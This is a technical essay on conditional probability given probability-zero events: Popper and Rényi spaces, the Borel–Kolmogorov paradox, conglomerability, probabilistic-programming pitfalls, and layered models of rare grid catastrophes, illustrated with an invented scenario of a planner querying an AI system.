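The second rule follows ordinary practice with the ratio formula. The first is less suitable for some purposes. Halpern mentions work in game theory where the only conditions are information that a player could receive in the game, and a wider event may not be something any player could learn.

In Popper's original version, every statement can be a condition, but some conditions are "abnormal", meaning that every statement has probability 1 given them. Contradictions are always abnormal, and other statements may be. Makinson gives an example with three outcomes, which we can take to be normal supply, a grid failure and the end of the world. If the condition allows normal supply, normal supply has probability 1. If it excludes normal supply but allows a grid failure, a grid failure has probability 1. If it allows only the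 end of the world, every statement has probability 1. A grid failure and the end of the world both have probability zero overall, but only the grid failure is usable as a condition.

An AI system could therefore satisfy Popper's axioms while treating a catastrophe as abnormal, which would make its reports conditional on that catastrophe as useless as reports conditional on a contradiction. Asking for the probabilities of both an event and its opposite under that condition would reveal the problem. Rényi's axioms do not allow such reports, because the two probabilities must add up to 1 under every permitted condition.

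Makinson credits Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum with a stricter system, published in 1940, in which only contradictions are abnormal, so every possible event has its own probability measure. Lester Dubins later studied the same idea for sets of outcomes, under the name "full conditional probability".

| Kind of space | Permitted conditions | Additivity | Can a condition be null given a wider one? |
|---|---|---|---|
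| Rényi space (1955) | Any class of non-empty events that satisfies the axioms | Countable | Yes |
| One-measure Rényi space (1970) | A bunch | Countable | No |
| Popper space | A class that obeys the two rules above | Finite, with countable as an option | Yes |
| Full conditional probability | Every non-empty event | Finite | Yes |

### Countable and finite additivity

Finite additivity requires the probabilities of mutually exclusive events to add up only when there are finitely many of them. This weaker rule makes it much easier to extend conditional probabilities. Dubins (1975), in *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations*, showed that many partial systems of conditional probabilities can be extended to every non-empty condition. Peter Krauss proved a related extension theorem in 1968. These theorems show that suitable values exist, but the extension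 is generally not unique, so they do not determine which values a planner should use.

We can sometimes permit every non-empty condition and keep countable additivity, but the results can be strange. In one of Halpern's examples, the points on the line from 0 to 1 are put in an order in which every non-empty set of points has a first member. This is not their usual left-to-right order. If a condition has positive length, probabilities given that condition are the ordinary ratios of lengths. If it has length zero, its first member gets probability 1. These values satisfy Rényi's axioms. But if a dart has landed on either 1/4 or 3/4, they make one of the two points certain, when the natural answer is 1/2 for each.

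We might hope to avoid such results by requiring the conditional probabilities to respect the symmetry of the uniform distribution. That is impossible if we want countable additivity and also want to permit the condition that the point is a rational number, which is a fraction of two whole numbers:

1. Bend the line from 0 to 1 into a circle, so that a point shifted past 1 comes round again from 0. The uniform distribution does not change under such shifts.
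2. A shift by a rational distance moves every rational point to another rational point. The set of rational points as a whole stays the same.
3. Translation symmetry therefore requires every rational point to have the same probability, given that the point is rational.
4. We can arrange the rational numbers in an infinite list, so countable additivity rules out equal probabilities for them, just as it does for the whole numbers.

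If we give up symmetry, we can list the rational points and give them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, although the order of the list is arbitrary. If we give up countable additivity, every rational point can have probability zero while the rational points in any arc have a combined probability equal to the length of the arc. The rational points from 0 up to 1/4 then have probability 1/4, because four shifted copies of that arc cover the circle. In Rényi's 1955 theory, we can instead exclude "the point is rational" from the permitted conditions.

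The conflict also arises when we divide the whole circle into classes, with two points in the same class if the distance between them is rational. A theorem in *Measurable tail disintegrations of the Haar integral are purely finitely additive* implies that conditional probabilities given these classes cannot be countably additive if they vary in a mathematically regular way and average back to the uniform distribution.

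*Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016) gives a similar reason for leaving countable additivity out of Popper's system: requiring it would make the system less useful for fair lotteries with infinitely many tickets.

One drawback of finite additivity is that conglomerability can fail even for a simple list of cases. Suppose that a fair coin decides how we choose a whole number. If it lands heads, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If it lands tails, we use a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each has probability zero. If we then learn that the number is 7, the probability of heads becomes 1, because 7 had a positive probability under heads and zero probability under tails. The same holds for every other number. The probability of tails is therefore 1/2 before we learn the number and zero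 afterwards, whichever number it is.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *The extent of non-conglomerability of finitely additive probabilities*, show how large such failures can be. Any finitely additive probability is a weighted mixture of a countably additive part and a purely finitely additive part. The weight of the second part is an upper limit on the size of the failure. In the coin example this weight is 1/2, and the failure reaches the limit because its size is the gap between 1/2 and zero.

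Keeping countable additivity can also cause a problem in Kolmogorov's approach, where a conditional probability depends on the result of a whole experiment. An event may not have conditional probability 1 even when the experiment shows that it happened. *Improper Regular Conditional Distributions* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2001) studies such cases. Rényi's first axiom rules them out for every permitted condition.

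For most AI probability reports, the choice between finite and countable additivity makes no practical difference. A finite set of reports mentions finitely many events, which divide the possible outcomes into finitely many groups. These groups can't form an infinite sequence of distinct non-empty events, so the two rules are the same. The choice starts to matter when a model has infinitely many cases, such as every possible duration of a power failure. Even then, a planner is unlikely to need a probability conditional on the duration being a rational number of hours.

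## Wording the condition so that it has one answer

Rényi's axioms let a modeller assign a conditional probability measure to a null event, but describing the event may not be enough to determine which measure to use. Two people can use the same model and the same null event and calculate different conditional probabilities, without either making a mistake. The best-known example is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, which concerns a circle on a sphere.

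### One circle, three answers

Suppose a meteorite is equally likely to land anywhere on a perfect sphere marked with latitude and longitude. A point is "polar" if its latitude is more than 60 degrees north or south. The area of a band of latitude is proportional to its height, measured along the axis through the poles. On a sphere of radius 1, each polar cap has height 1 − sin 60°, which is about 0.134, and the whole sphere has height 2. The two caps together therefore cover about 0.134 of the surface, which is the probability of a polar landing.

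Now suppose the meteorite lands on the Greenwich meridian, extended over both poles into a full circle. A circle has no area, so this event has probability zero. How likely is a polar landing, given that the meteorite lands on this circle?

Every landing point lies on some circle of longitude, and these circles are all alike. If the probability of a polar landing is the same given each circle, it should equal the overall probability, 0.134. But polar points make up 120 of each circle's 360 degrees, and all parts of the circle are alike, which suggests a probability of 1/3.

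Easwaran gives a construction that leads to yet another answer. The circle stays where it is, but the map is redrawn so that the new poles are the points where the circle crosses the old equator. The circle is still a line of longitude, but its polar points are now the ones within 30 degrees of the new equator. Half of the sphere's surface lies within 30 degrees of any equator, so the argument that gave 0.134 now gives 1/2.

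The answers differ because they come from different thin regions around the circle. The region between two neighbouring lines of longitude is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles, so little of its area is polar. A ribbon of constant width has about a third of its area near the poles. Both regions shrink to the same circle as they get thinner, but the polar share of their area approaches a different limit in each case.

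| Regions that shrink to the circle | Probability of a polar landing |
|---|---|
| Slices between lines of longitude | 0.134 |
| Ribbons of constant width | 0.333 |
| Slices between lines of longitude on the redrawn map | 0.5 |

In *The Borel-Kolmogorov paradox is your paradox too*, Meehan and Zhang (2020) argue that the paradox is a puzzle whichever mathematical formalism we use. They show that it also arises for physical chances, with examples such as a projectile launched at an obstacle.

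### Two instruments with the same error

The paradox can also affect ordinary risk reports. Suppose two instruments measure the load on a power line. Their errors, X and Y, are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 megawatt (MW). If the two errors are exactly equal, how likely is it that both instruments are wrong by more than 1 MW?

We can write "the errors are equal" as X − Y = 0 or as X/Y = 1. These describe the same event, apart from the case where both errors are zero. But Easwaran cites a textbook exercise showing that the two forms give different conditional probabilities.

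If we learn the difference, X − Y:

1. For two independent standard normal errors, the sum X + Y is independent of the difference. Learning that the difference is 0 therefore tells us nothing about the sum.
2. When X and Y are equal, X is above 1 or below −1 exactly when the sum is above 2 or below −2.
3. The sum has mean 0 and standard deviation √2. It is therefore outside this range with the same probability that a standard normal quantity is more than √2 from zero, which is 0.157.

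If we learn the ratio, X/Y:

1. Plot the two errors as a point on a graph. The ratio depends only on the point's direction from the centre, and for these errors the direction is independent of the distance. Learning the ratio tells us nothing about the distance.
2. When X and Y are equal, X is above 1 or below −1 exactly when the distance is more than √2.
3. The probability that the distance exceeds r is exp(−r²/2). For r = √2 this is exp(−1), or 0.368.

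On the graph, the points where X − Y is almost 0 form a strip of constant width. The points where X/Y is almost 1 form two wedges that widen away from the centre and so include more of the large errors.

The answers differ even when "equal" means only approximately equal. If it means that the difference between the errors is within 0.1 of 0, the probability that both errors exceed 1 MW is about 0.147. If it means that their ratio is within 0.1 of 1, the probability is about 0.349. Both conditions have positive probability, so the ratio formula applies, and the answers differ because the events differ. If a planner insists on exact equality, the wording doesn't show whether the condition is on the difference or the ratio.

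If the two readings agree, we learn that X − Y is 0. We could not learn the ratio of the errors without knowing the true load. So 0.157 is the better answer here for a planner who knows only that the readings agree.

### Kolmogorov's remedy

Kolmogorov held that we cannot sensibly condition on an isolated null event. His alternative is to start with a partition, such as all the lines of longitude or all the possible values of X − Y, and assign conditional probabilities to the whole partition at once. This is known as regular conditional probability. Rescorla (2023), in *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, sets out the requirements, which for a partition amount to these:

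- Each member of the partition has its own probability measure.
- The probability of A depends only on which member contains the true outcome, and varies between members in a regular enough way for us to average it.
- If G is any suitable collection of members, averaging the conditional probabilities of A over G gives back P(A and G).

The last requirement is an integral, written

P(A and G) = ∫ P(A|ω) dP(ω), taken over the outcomes ω in G.

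It extends the total probability rule to partitions with uncountably many members. For countable partitions whose members all have positive probability, it gives the same answers as the ratio formula.

On the sphere, the requirement means that the conditional probabilities of a polar landing must average 0.134 over all longitudes, so if they are all the same, each must be 0.134. On the redrawn map, the same event must have probability 1/2 conditional on the same circle. The two answers do not contradict each other because they belong to different partitions. *Conditioning using conditional expectations* defends this theory as the proper way to condition on null events, including those in the paradox.

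Naming the partition is not enough to determine a single answer. We can replace the measure for the Greenwich circle with any other, leave the remaining circles alone, and still meet the requirements, because one circle has probability zero and so no average changes. Rescorla points out that there are infinitely many acceptable rules whenever the ratio formula doesn't determine the conditional probability. We can rule out such changes by requiring the conditional probabilities to vary smoothly from one member of the partition to the next, because the Greenwich circle must then agree with its neighbours.

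Some kinds of information cause more trouble. Rescorla describes a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Suppose we learn, for every set of numbers that someone could list, whether the number is in it. This identifies the number, because a single number is also such a set. But a rule that ignores the information and keeps the original distribution satisfies all of Kolmogorov's requirements, even though it gives probability zero to the number we have identified. The trouble largely disappears if the partition consists of the values of one measured quantity. Saad (2026) states in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* that, in ordinary models, we can then choose measures that give probability 1 to the value we have learned, except perhaps for a set of values with total probability zero.

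### One answer per event, or conglomerability

According to Easwaran, we can either keep conditional probability as a function of two events, so that P(A|C) has one value, or make it depend on the partition as well. If we keep a single value, we must give up conglomerability for some partitions.

In Rényi's spaces, an event has a single probability given each permitted condition. Myrvold constructs a space of this kind that permits every circle on the sphere as a condition and spreads probability evenly round each one. It treats all rotations of the sphere alike, and the probability of a polar landing is 1/3 given any circle of longitude. But the overall probability is still 0.134. This is a failure of conglomerability, which requires the overall probability to lie within the range of the conditional ones. Rényi's axioms rule out such failures only for countably many cases, and there are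 uncountably many circles of longitude.

A modeller can avoid this failure by allowing fewer conditions. A Rényi space could include the lines of longitude for one pair of poles, use the measures that give 0.134, and exclude all other circles. The product rule permits this because each line has probability zero given the whole sphere. The modeller has then chosen a partition, although the notation P(A|C) doesn't show it.

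Countable additivity does not guarantee conglomerability for larger partitions. Easwaran reports theorems by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showing that probabilities which are countably additive, but not additive over some larger family of events, are not conglomerable for some partition. Asking an AI system which of two outcomes is more likely, instead of asking for a number, does not avoid the problem either. *The qualitative paradox of non-conglomerability* shows that, under plausible assumptions, a similar conflict arises when a person only compares how confident they are in different propositions.

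### Why conglomerability matters for bets and accuracy

Suppose an AI system reports a probability of 0.134 for a polar landing but will report 1/3 once it learns the longitude, whatever the longitude is. If it treats its reports as fair prices, someone can pay it 0.134 for a bet that pays 1 if the landing is polar, then sell the bet back for 0.333 once the longitude is known. They make a profit of 0.199 wherever the meteorite lands.

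A Dutch book is a set of acceptable bets that guarantees a loss. Rescorla proves in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* that following Kolmogorov's rule is the only way to avoid a sure loss in a class of situations where a person learns something that had probability zero. His later paper extends the result to people who become certain of something false, which matters in practice because instruments can give wrong readings. In one of his examples, a navigator works out a ship's position from an incorrectly measured distance to a landmark.

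Arguing from accuracy rather than bets, Easwaran has proved that a plan for responding to whichever member of a partition turns out to be true maximises expected accuracy only if it is conglomerable over that partition. On the sphere, we can measure inaccuracy by the squared difference between the report and the outcome, counting a polar landing as 1 and any other as 0. A system that reports 0.134 at every longitude has an expected error of 0.116, while one that reports 1/3 at every longitude has an expected error of 0.156. The second system would also be badly calibrated, because over many landings only about 13 in 100 would be polar.

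Conglomerability also has a scientific argument in its favor. If it fails, a researcher can know before an experiment that any result will make a hypothesis more probable. That would be strange evidence, since the researcher could raise the probability without doing the experiment.

Easwaran accepts that none of these arguments is conclusive. Someone may deny that betting losses or expected accuracy are relevant to what it is rational to believe, and the arguments have less force if the probabilities represent physical chances. The arguments are strongest when someone will learn which member of the partition is true, as when a planner will receive a reading and then ask an AI system for an updated report.

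### Whether the event alone should be enough

The statisticians Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld reject dependence on the partition. Easwaran quotes them calling it "unacceptable from the point of view of the statistician", who learns that two quantities are equal and must then work out the distribution of another. The statistician has learned a fact about the world but apparently nothing about a partition. Hájek's dart example likewise specifies that the dart landed on 1/4 or 3/4 without mentioning how anyone found out.

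Easwaran replies that real applications always supply a partition, and that ignoring it causes errors even when no probability is zero. For example, two of three prisoners will be executed, and each of the three is equally likely to be spared. Prisoner 3 asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard names Prisoner 1. Prisoner 3 reasons that the survivor must be Prisoner 2 or himself, and wrongly concludes that his chance of survival has risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

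This is a mistake, because "Prisoner 1 will die" and "Prisoner 2 will die" can both be true and so do not form a partition, whereas the guard's two possible answers do. Suppose the guard picks at random when Prisoners 1 and 2 will both die. The guard then names Prisoner 1 whenever Prisoner 2 is spared, which has probability 1/3, and in half of the cases where Prisoner 3 is spared, which adds 1/6. The total is 1/2, so Prisoner 3's chance of survival given that answer is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is still 1/3.

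This is a good reply for experiments, where the design fixes the possible results in advance. It is less convincing for a question typed into an AI system. The prompt "if the two errors are equal" does not come with an experiment, and the system may calculate with the difference, the ratio or something else without mentioning it. Kadane and colleagues have identified a real difficulty, but it doesn't follow that the event has a single correct answer. The prompt leaves out information that the planner can supply.

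### Symmetry is a choice

When the answer to a question about a null event seems obvious, it is often because of symmetry. Myrvold argues that in these cases we choose to impose a symmetry, and that the problem does not require it.

Hájek's dart lands at a random position X between 0 and 1. Given that it landed on 1/4 or 3/4, the obvious probability that it landed on 1/4 is 1/2. Myrvold describes the same dart by the square root of its position, Y = √X, so the two points become 1/2 and about 0.866. Y is not uniform, because its probability density (the probability per unit of length near a point) is 2y at the point y. The density is 1 at the lower point and about 1.73 at the upper one, so a narrow interval around the upper point is about 1.73 times as probable as an equally narrow interval around the lower point. On this reasoning, the probability of the lower point is 1/(1 + 1.73), or about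 0.366, instead of 0.5, although only the description of the dart's position has changed.

We could avoid the conflict by adopting the rule that, when every individual point has probability zero, the points in any finite set are equally probable given that set. Myrvold shows that this rule has odd results. Suppose that a quantity almost certainly lies very close to 1/2. Given that it is exactly 1/2 or exactly 9/10, the rule still makes the two values equally probable.

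On the sphere, too, symmetry gives a definite answer only after we decide which symmetries count. Rotations leave the sphere's uniform distribution unchanged, but so does any rearrangement of the points on a single circle, because the circle has no area. We can't require conditional probabilities to be unchanged by all of these rearrangements, because no distribution on a circle with infinitely many points is. If we require them to be unchanged only by rotations, each circle must have the uniform distribution, and the answer is 1/3. Myrvold has no objection to this requirement as long as we state it.

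His criticism is mathematically right, but a planner can still proceed. Suppose a device reports only how far the dart is from the middle of the line, and the report is 1/4. The possible reports form a partition, and the positions 1/4 and 3/4 are equally probable given this report, so Hájek's answer of 1/2 is correct for that device. A device that used the square root of the position could give 0.366 instead.

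### The same problem in software

An AI system might answer a risk question by writing and running a probabilistic program, which is code that describes a statistical model. The program draws random values and uses "observe" statements to record measurements. Pyro, Stan and PyMC are widely used languages for writing such programs. An exact reading of height or temperature usually has probability zero, so the software needs some way to condition on it.

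A common method is to run the program many times, give each run a weight that reflects how well it fits the observations, and take a weighted average. For a continuous reading, the weight is a probability density. Jacobs (2021), in *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming*, shows that using densities as weights can make the answer depend on the units of the reading.

In one of his programs, a person's height has mean 1.7 metres and standard deviation 0.5 metres. Depending on a coin toss, the program observes either a measurement of exactly 2 metres, with a typical error of 0.1 metres, or nothing. The problem is to find the average height.

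- In metres, the density of the reading is about 0.66, and the runs that include it have an average height of 1.99. Runs with no observation have weight 1 and an average of 1.70. The weighted average is (1.70 + 0.66 × 1.99) / 1.66, or about 1.81 metres.
- In centimetres, the density is 0.0066 because each unit is a hundred times smaller. The runs with an observation now count for almost nothing, and the average is about 170.2 centimetres.

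Jacobs got results close to these when he ran the two versions. He argues that the correct answer is 1.70 metres. The condition is "there was no measurement, or the measurement was exactly 2 metres", which has probability 1/2, and the exact measurement adds nothing to that probability. The ratio formula therefore applies, and the software can be wrong even when the condition has positive probability.

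Another of his examples matches the two instruments. Two sound levels x and y have means of 10 and 15, each with standard deviation 5, and the program conditions on x and y being equal. A second version conditions on the corresponding energies, exp(x) and exp(y), being equal, which happens exactly when x and y are equal. We calculate that the average of x given equality is 12.5 in the first version and 0 in the second. The energy version requires a much closer match between high sound levels than between low ones, so it gives low levels more weight. Jacobs notes that in Hakaru, a language that lets programmers state an exact condition, the answer can also depend on which formula they use for the same event.

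His remedy is to have programmers replace each exact value with an interval and state its width. The software then calculates the limit as all the intervals shrink together. The result doesn't depend on the units, because a width of 0.01 metres is the same as a width of 1 centimetre.

The widths can still determine the answer when the condition contains "or". In another example, a coin toss decides whether we measure a person's height or weight, and the condition is that we get either a height of 2 metres or a weight of 90 kilograms. In Saad's general formula, each possibility counts in proportion to its density times the width of its interval. With Jacobs's figures, the probability that we measured height is about 0.38 if the height interval is 1 centimetre wide and the weight interval is 1 kilogram wide, and about 0.86 if the weight interval is only 100 grams wide. Shrinking both intervals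 in the same proportion doesn't change either probability.

Saad has two criticisms of this approach. One is that conditions such as "2 metres or 90 kilograms" do not form a partition. That condition overlaps with "1 metre or 90 kilograms", because both include the cases where we measured a weight of 90 kilograms. The statements about the prisoners overlapped in the same way. No single measured quantity could therefore have these conditions as its different values.

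The other criticism is that the limits do not form a probability distribution over all events:

1. Let C be a null event, and let C1, C2, C3 and so on be events of positive probability that shrink to C.
2. The probability of C given any of these events is zero, so its limit is zero.
3. The probability of C1 given C2, C3 and every later event is 1, so its limit is 1. The same is true of C2, C3 and the rest.
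4. Under a countably additive measure, the probability of C would have to be the limit of the probabilities of C1, C2, C3 and so on, which is 1. But step 2 gives it probability zero.

This conflicts with Rényi's first axiom, which requires C to have probability 1 given itself. The answer about the instruments still holds, because the limit for "both errors exceed 1 MW" exists and is 0.157. But a modeller who wants a full measure for a Rényi space must use the limits only for suitable events, such as ranges of X, and then build a measure that agrees with those limits and gives C probability 1.

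Saad instead recommends that each program name one observable quantity and condition on its value. If X is standard normal and we observe that X² is 4, then X is 2 or −2 with probability 1/2 each. Standard software often cannot calculate this, because none of its random draws of X will have a square of exactly 4. Users therefore pretend that the measurement had a small error, which changes the model.

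*Declarative Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains* (2023) avoids the ambiguity with a language that accepts only direct comparisons involving random quantities as null conditions. The paper justifies this restriction on the grounds that a condition should be the outcome of an experiment that produces a number, such as a tape measure reading.

Ackerman, Freer and Roy prove in *On the computability of conditional probability* (2010) that a computer can generate some pairs of random quantities for which no program can calculate the distribution of one given the other. They also show that the calculation becomes possible if the observed quantity includes suitable random noise. Real instruments have such noise, so the first result is less of an obstacle to a planner than the ambiguity about what the instrument measured.

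### A rule for questions to an AI system

A question about a condition of probability zero should name the event and either the partition it comes from or the sequence of larger events that shrinks to it. The planner can usually do this by naming the quantity somebody would measure, its unit, and the range of readings that counts as the event.

Suppose a planner asks how likely the hospitals are to keep their power for a week if the grid fails when demand exactly equals capacity. Capacity is 60,000 MW in winter and 30,000 MW in summer. When demand is close to capacity, a gap between them of any given number of megawatts is equally likely in the two seasons. The hospitals keep their power with probability 0.2 in winter and 0.5 in summer.

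If "equal" means within 100 MW, winter and summer are equally likely given the condition, and the answer is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35. If it means within 1% of capacity, the range is 600 MW on each side in winter but 300 MW in summer. Winter is then twice as likely as summer, and the answer is 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.30. Narrowing the ranges to 1 MW or 0.01% changes neither answer. An AI system given only the words "exactly equals" could defend either number.

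The following rewordings remove the ambiguity.

| Ambiguous condition | Condition with one answer |
|---|---|
| Demand exactly equals capacity | Demand is within 100 MW of capacity |
| The two instruments have the same error | The two readings differ by less than 0.1 MW |
| The wind speed is exactly 150 km/h or the flood depth is exactly 3 m | The wind speed is within 5 km/h of 150 km/h, or the flood depth is within 10 cm of 3 m |

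The ratio formula gives a single answer for each reworded condition, whichever partition we have in mind. The planner should choose the ranges to match the instruments or the decision, because a different range may give a different answer.

When a model needs an exact condition, for example because its equations use exact values, the modeller should record the partition or the shrinking sequence next to the conditional probabilities. Rényi's axioms allow any of the three answers for the circle on the sphere, so someone checking the model later cannot tell from the axioms which one the modeller meant.

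## Building a model in layers for rare catastrophes

Even when a condition is worded precisely, a modeller still has to supply the probabilities given it. Choosing them separately for each condition can easily break the product rule. It is safer to write down an ordered list of measures and calculate every conditional probability from it. Two theorems from the 1950s establish how much such a list can represent.

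### The theorems of Rényi and Császár

Rényi (1956) proved the main theorem in *On Conditional Probability Spaces Generated by a Dimensionally Ordered Set of Measures*. The word "dimensionally" makes sense in geometry. A flat sheet has zero volume, and its length is infinite because no finite piece of infinitely thin thread could cover it. Only its area is both positive and finite.

Halpern sets out the general definition. The measures come in a fixed order, their total sizes may be infinite, and they meet two requirements:

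- Every permitted condition has a positive, finite size under at least one measure.
- If an event has a finite size under one measure, it has size zero under every earlier measure.

So exactly one measure handles each condition. If two measures gave a condition positive, finite sizes, the second requirement would make its size zero under the earlier measure, contradicting the assumption that it was positive. P(A|C) is then the size of "A and C" divided by the size of C, both under the measure that handles C.

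For Hájek's dart, the list can be length followed by a count of points. An interval has positive length and infinitely many points, so length applies. The condition "1/4 or 3/4" has length zero and contains two points, so the count applies and gives each point a probability of 1/2. The set of rational points has length zero and infinitely many points, so neither measure applies. It is therefore not a permitted condition, and the conflict between symmetry and countable additivity doesn't arise.

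The modeller still chooses the measures. On the sphere, if the first measure is area and the second is ordinary length, the probability that a landing is polar, given that it is on the Greenwich circle, is 1/3. A second measure that gives more weight to points near the equator can make it 0.134 instead.

By Rényi's theorem, every Rényi space comes from an ordered family of this kind, provided that "B or C" is a permitted condition whenever B and C both are. The definition of coherent reports includes the same requirement. The one-measure spaces of 1970 are the case where the family has one member.

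According to Halpern, Ákos Császár extended the result in 1955 to classes of conditions that lack this property. The extension must involve some further requirement, because the circular reports about storms, cyberattacks and equipment faults satisfy the axioms even though no ordered family can produce them. Each pair of causes would need a measure that gives both members a positive, finite size. The pairs overlap, so the second requirement would force all three pairs to use the same measure, and a single measure cannot produce circular odds.

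### Finding the layers in a finite model

With finitely many outcomes, the measures can be ordinary probability measures, or layers. Halpern shows how to recover them from any finite Popper space:

1. Start with the condition that includes every outcome. Find the smallest event that has probability 1 given this condition. The probabilities given that event are layer 0.
2. Set the outcomes in that event aside. If the remaining outcomes form a permitted condition, find the smallest event that has probability 1 given that they contain the true outcome. The probabilities given this event are layer 1.
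3. Repeat until no outcomes remain, or until the remaining ones do not form a permitted condition.

Each outcome has positive probability in at most one layer, so there cannot be more layers than outcomes. We calculate P(A|C) by finding the first layer that gives C a positive probability and applying the ratio formula within it.

A modeller can also start with the layers and derive the conditional probabilities from them. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2023), in *The relationship between strong belief and assumption*, give a short proof that the resulting probabilities always obey the product rule. Probabilities given C come from the first layer that gives C a positive probability. If that layer also gives "B and C" a positive probability, all the numbers in the product rule come from the same layer, and the rule is ordinary arithmetic. If it gives "B and C" probability zero, then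 P(B|C) and P(A and B|C) are both zero, so both sides of the rule are zero. The modeller can therefore choose the layers freely without making the answers incoherent.

### A model with seven scenarios

Suppose that exactly one of the following scenarios will happen in a country next year. The probabilities are invented.

| Layer | Scenario | Probability within the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | s1: no large blackout | 0.9 |
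| 0 | s2: regional blackouts only | 0.1 |
| 1 | s3: a winter storm brings down the national grid | 0.6 |
| 1 | s4: a cyberattack brings down the national grid | 0.3 |
| 1 | s5: an equipment fault brings down the national grid | 0.1 |
| 2 | s6: a solar storm destroys most of the grid's large transformers | 0.5 |
| 2 | s7: a high-altitude nuclear explosion destroys most of them | 0.5 |

The whole grid fails in every scenario from s3 to s7, so a national failure has probability zero in layer 0. Its true probability is positive, as we saw earlier, but a modeller might simplify it to zero because it is tiny and nobody knows its value.

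Three calculations illustrate the method:

- P(s4|s3 or s4) = 1/3. Layer 0 gives the condition probability zero and layer 1 gives it 0.9, so the answer is 0.3/0.9.
- P(s6|s4 or s6) = 0. Layer 1 gives the condition probability 0.3, all of which belongs to s4.
- P(s6|s6 or s7) = 1/2. Layers 0 and 1 both give the condition probability zero, and layer 2 divides its probability equally between the two scenarios.

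To check the product rule, let C be a national failure, let B be "s3 or s4", and let A be s4. Then P(A|B and C) is 1/3 and P(B|C) is 0.9. Their product is 0.3, which equals P(A and B|C).

To answer the planner's question, suppose that the hospitals keep their power for a week with probability 0.2 in s3, 0.5 in s4 and 0.8 in s5. Layer 1 handles the condition "the national grid fails", so the probability given that condition is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35. If the hospitals keep their power with probability 0.1 in s6 and 0.02 in s7, the probability given that most of the transformers are destroyed is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06.

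The seven scenarios can be combined into 127 conditions. Because the probabilities in each layer add up to 1, the modeller has to choose only the order of the layers and four numbers. These choices determine the probability of every scenario given each condition. Asking an AI system for the odds within each layer takes far fewer questions than asking about each condition separately.

### Replacing the layers with small probabilities

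An ordinary probability measure can approximate the layers. For a small positive number e, we multiply the probabilities in layer 0 by 1, in layer 1 by e and in layer 2 by e², then divide them all by 1 + e + e² so that they sum to 1. If e is 0.001, s1 has probability 0.899, s4 about 0.0003 and s6 about 0.0000005. Every scenario has a positive probability, so the ratio formula works for every condition.

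| Conditional probability | e = 0.1 | e = 0.01 | e = 0.001 | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s4, given s3 or s4 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1/3 |
| s6, given s6 or s7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| s6, given s4 or s6 | 0.143 | 0.016 | 0.0017 | 0 |
| Hospitals keep their power, given a national failure | 0.324 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.35 |

Answers within one layer don't depend on e, because it cancels. When we compare two scenarios in different layers, the probability of the one in the later layer approaches 0 and the probability of the other approaches 1. If a condition covers scenarios in more than one layer, as a national failure does, the answer approaches the one from the first layer that gives the condition a positive probability.

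A finite layered model therefore records the limit of ordinary models whose rare scenarios become ever rarer. An ordinary model with small enough probabilities can approximate any answer the layered model gives, but the layered model doesn't require anyone to choose e. The modeller can say that a storm is twice as likely as a cyberattack to bring down the grid without saying how likely either is, and rounding a tiny probability to zero cannot destroy the answer.

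The layers don't record how much less likely each one is than the one before it. They would be the same whether a national failure had probability one in a thousand or one in a billion, but a planner deciding how much to spend on generators needs to know which. Treating a modest difference in likelihood as infinite can also distort the conditional probabilities. If layer 2 is only a tenth as likely as layer 1, the correct probability of a solar storm, given that the cause was a solar storm or a cyberattack, is about 14%, but the layers give zero. Scenarios belong in the same layer if someone can state reasonable odds between them.

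Layers do not solve the stubbornness problem described earlier. If the true probability of a national failure is one in a million, a warning that is 100,000 times as likely before a failure as at other times should raise that probability to about 9%. But if layer 0 gives the warning any positive probability, the layered model keeps the probability of failure at zero after the warning.

Claims with probability 1 in a layered model can be just as hard to revise. "Most of the transformers survive" is true in s1 to s5. It has probability 1 in layers 0 and 1, so it keeps probability 1 under every condition that doesn't exclude it, including "a cyberattack brings down the grid or a solar storm destroys the transformers". Brandenburger and colleagues call such a claim "strongly believed". Game theorists use the idea to describe a player who continues to regard an opponent as rational after a surprising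 move, as long as the evidence permits. Somebody should check that each claim of this kind in a catastrophe model deserves so much confidence.

### Lexicographic and infinitesimal probabilities

Economists use a similar list of probability measures, called a lexicographic probability system. The name refers to dictionary order, where a later letter matters only if the earlier ones are the same. Similarly, when someone compares two bets, a later measure matters only if the bets have equal expected values under all the earlier ones. Halpern focuses on the version that Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel published in 1991.

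The measures in a lexicographic system can give positive probability to the same outcome. Suppose the first measure gives heads and tails 1/2 each, and the second gives heads probability 1. A person with these probabilities would rather win 1 unit on heads than 1 unit on tails, but would rather win any larger amount on tails than 1 unit on heads. In effect, heads is more likely by an amount too small to outweigh any difference in the prizes. No Popper space can represent this preference, because a Popper space uses only the first measure that gives the condition a positive probability.

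Another approach keeps a single measure and makes e an infinitesimal. Each conditional probability is then a ratio that may differ infinitesimally from an ordinary number, so we round it to the nearest one. In the seven-scenario model, this gives exactly the same answers as the layers.

Halpern shows when these approaches are equivalent. For layers to match a Popper space, each layer must assign probability 1 to some event that every earlier layer assigns probability 0. The layers of the seven-scenario model meet this requirement, but the two measures for the coin do not.

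| Comparison | Finitely many outcomes | Infinitely many outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Popper spaces and layers that meet this requirement | One-to-one match | One-to-one match if both are countably additive |
| Lexicographic systems and infinitesimal probabilities | One-to-one match, if we count two systems as the same when they rank all bets alike | Every lexicographic system has an infinitesimal equivalent, but the converse is false |
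| Popper spaces and infinitesimal probabilities | One-to-one match, if we ignore infinitesimal differences between conditional probabilities | The same |

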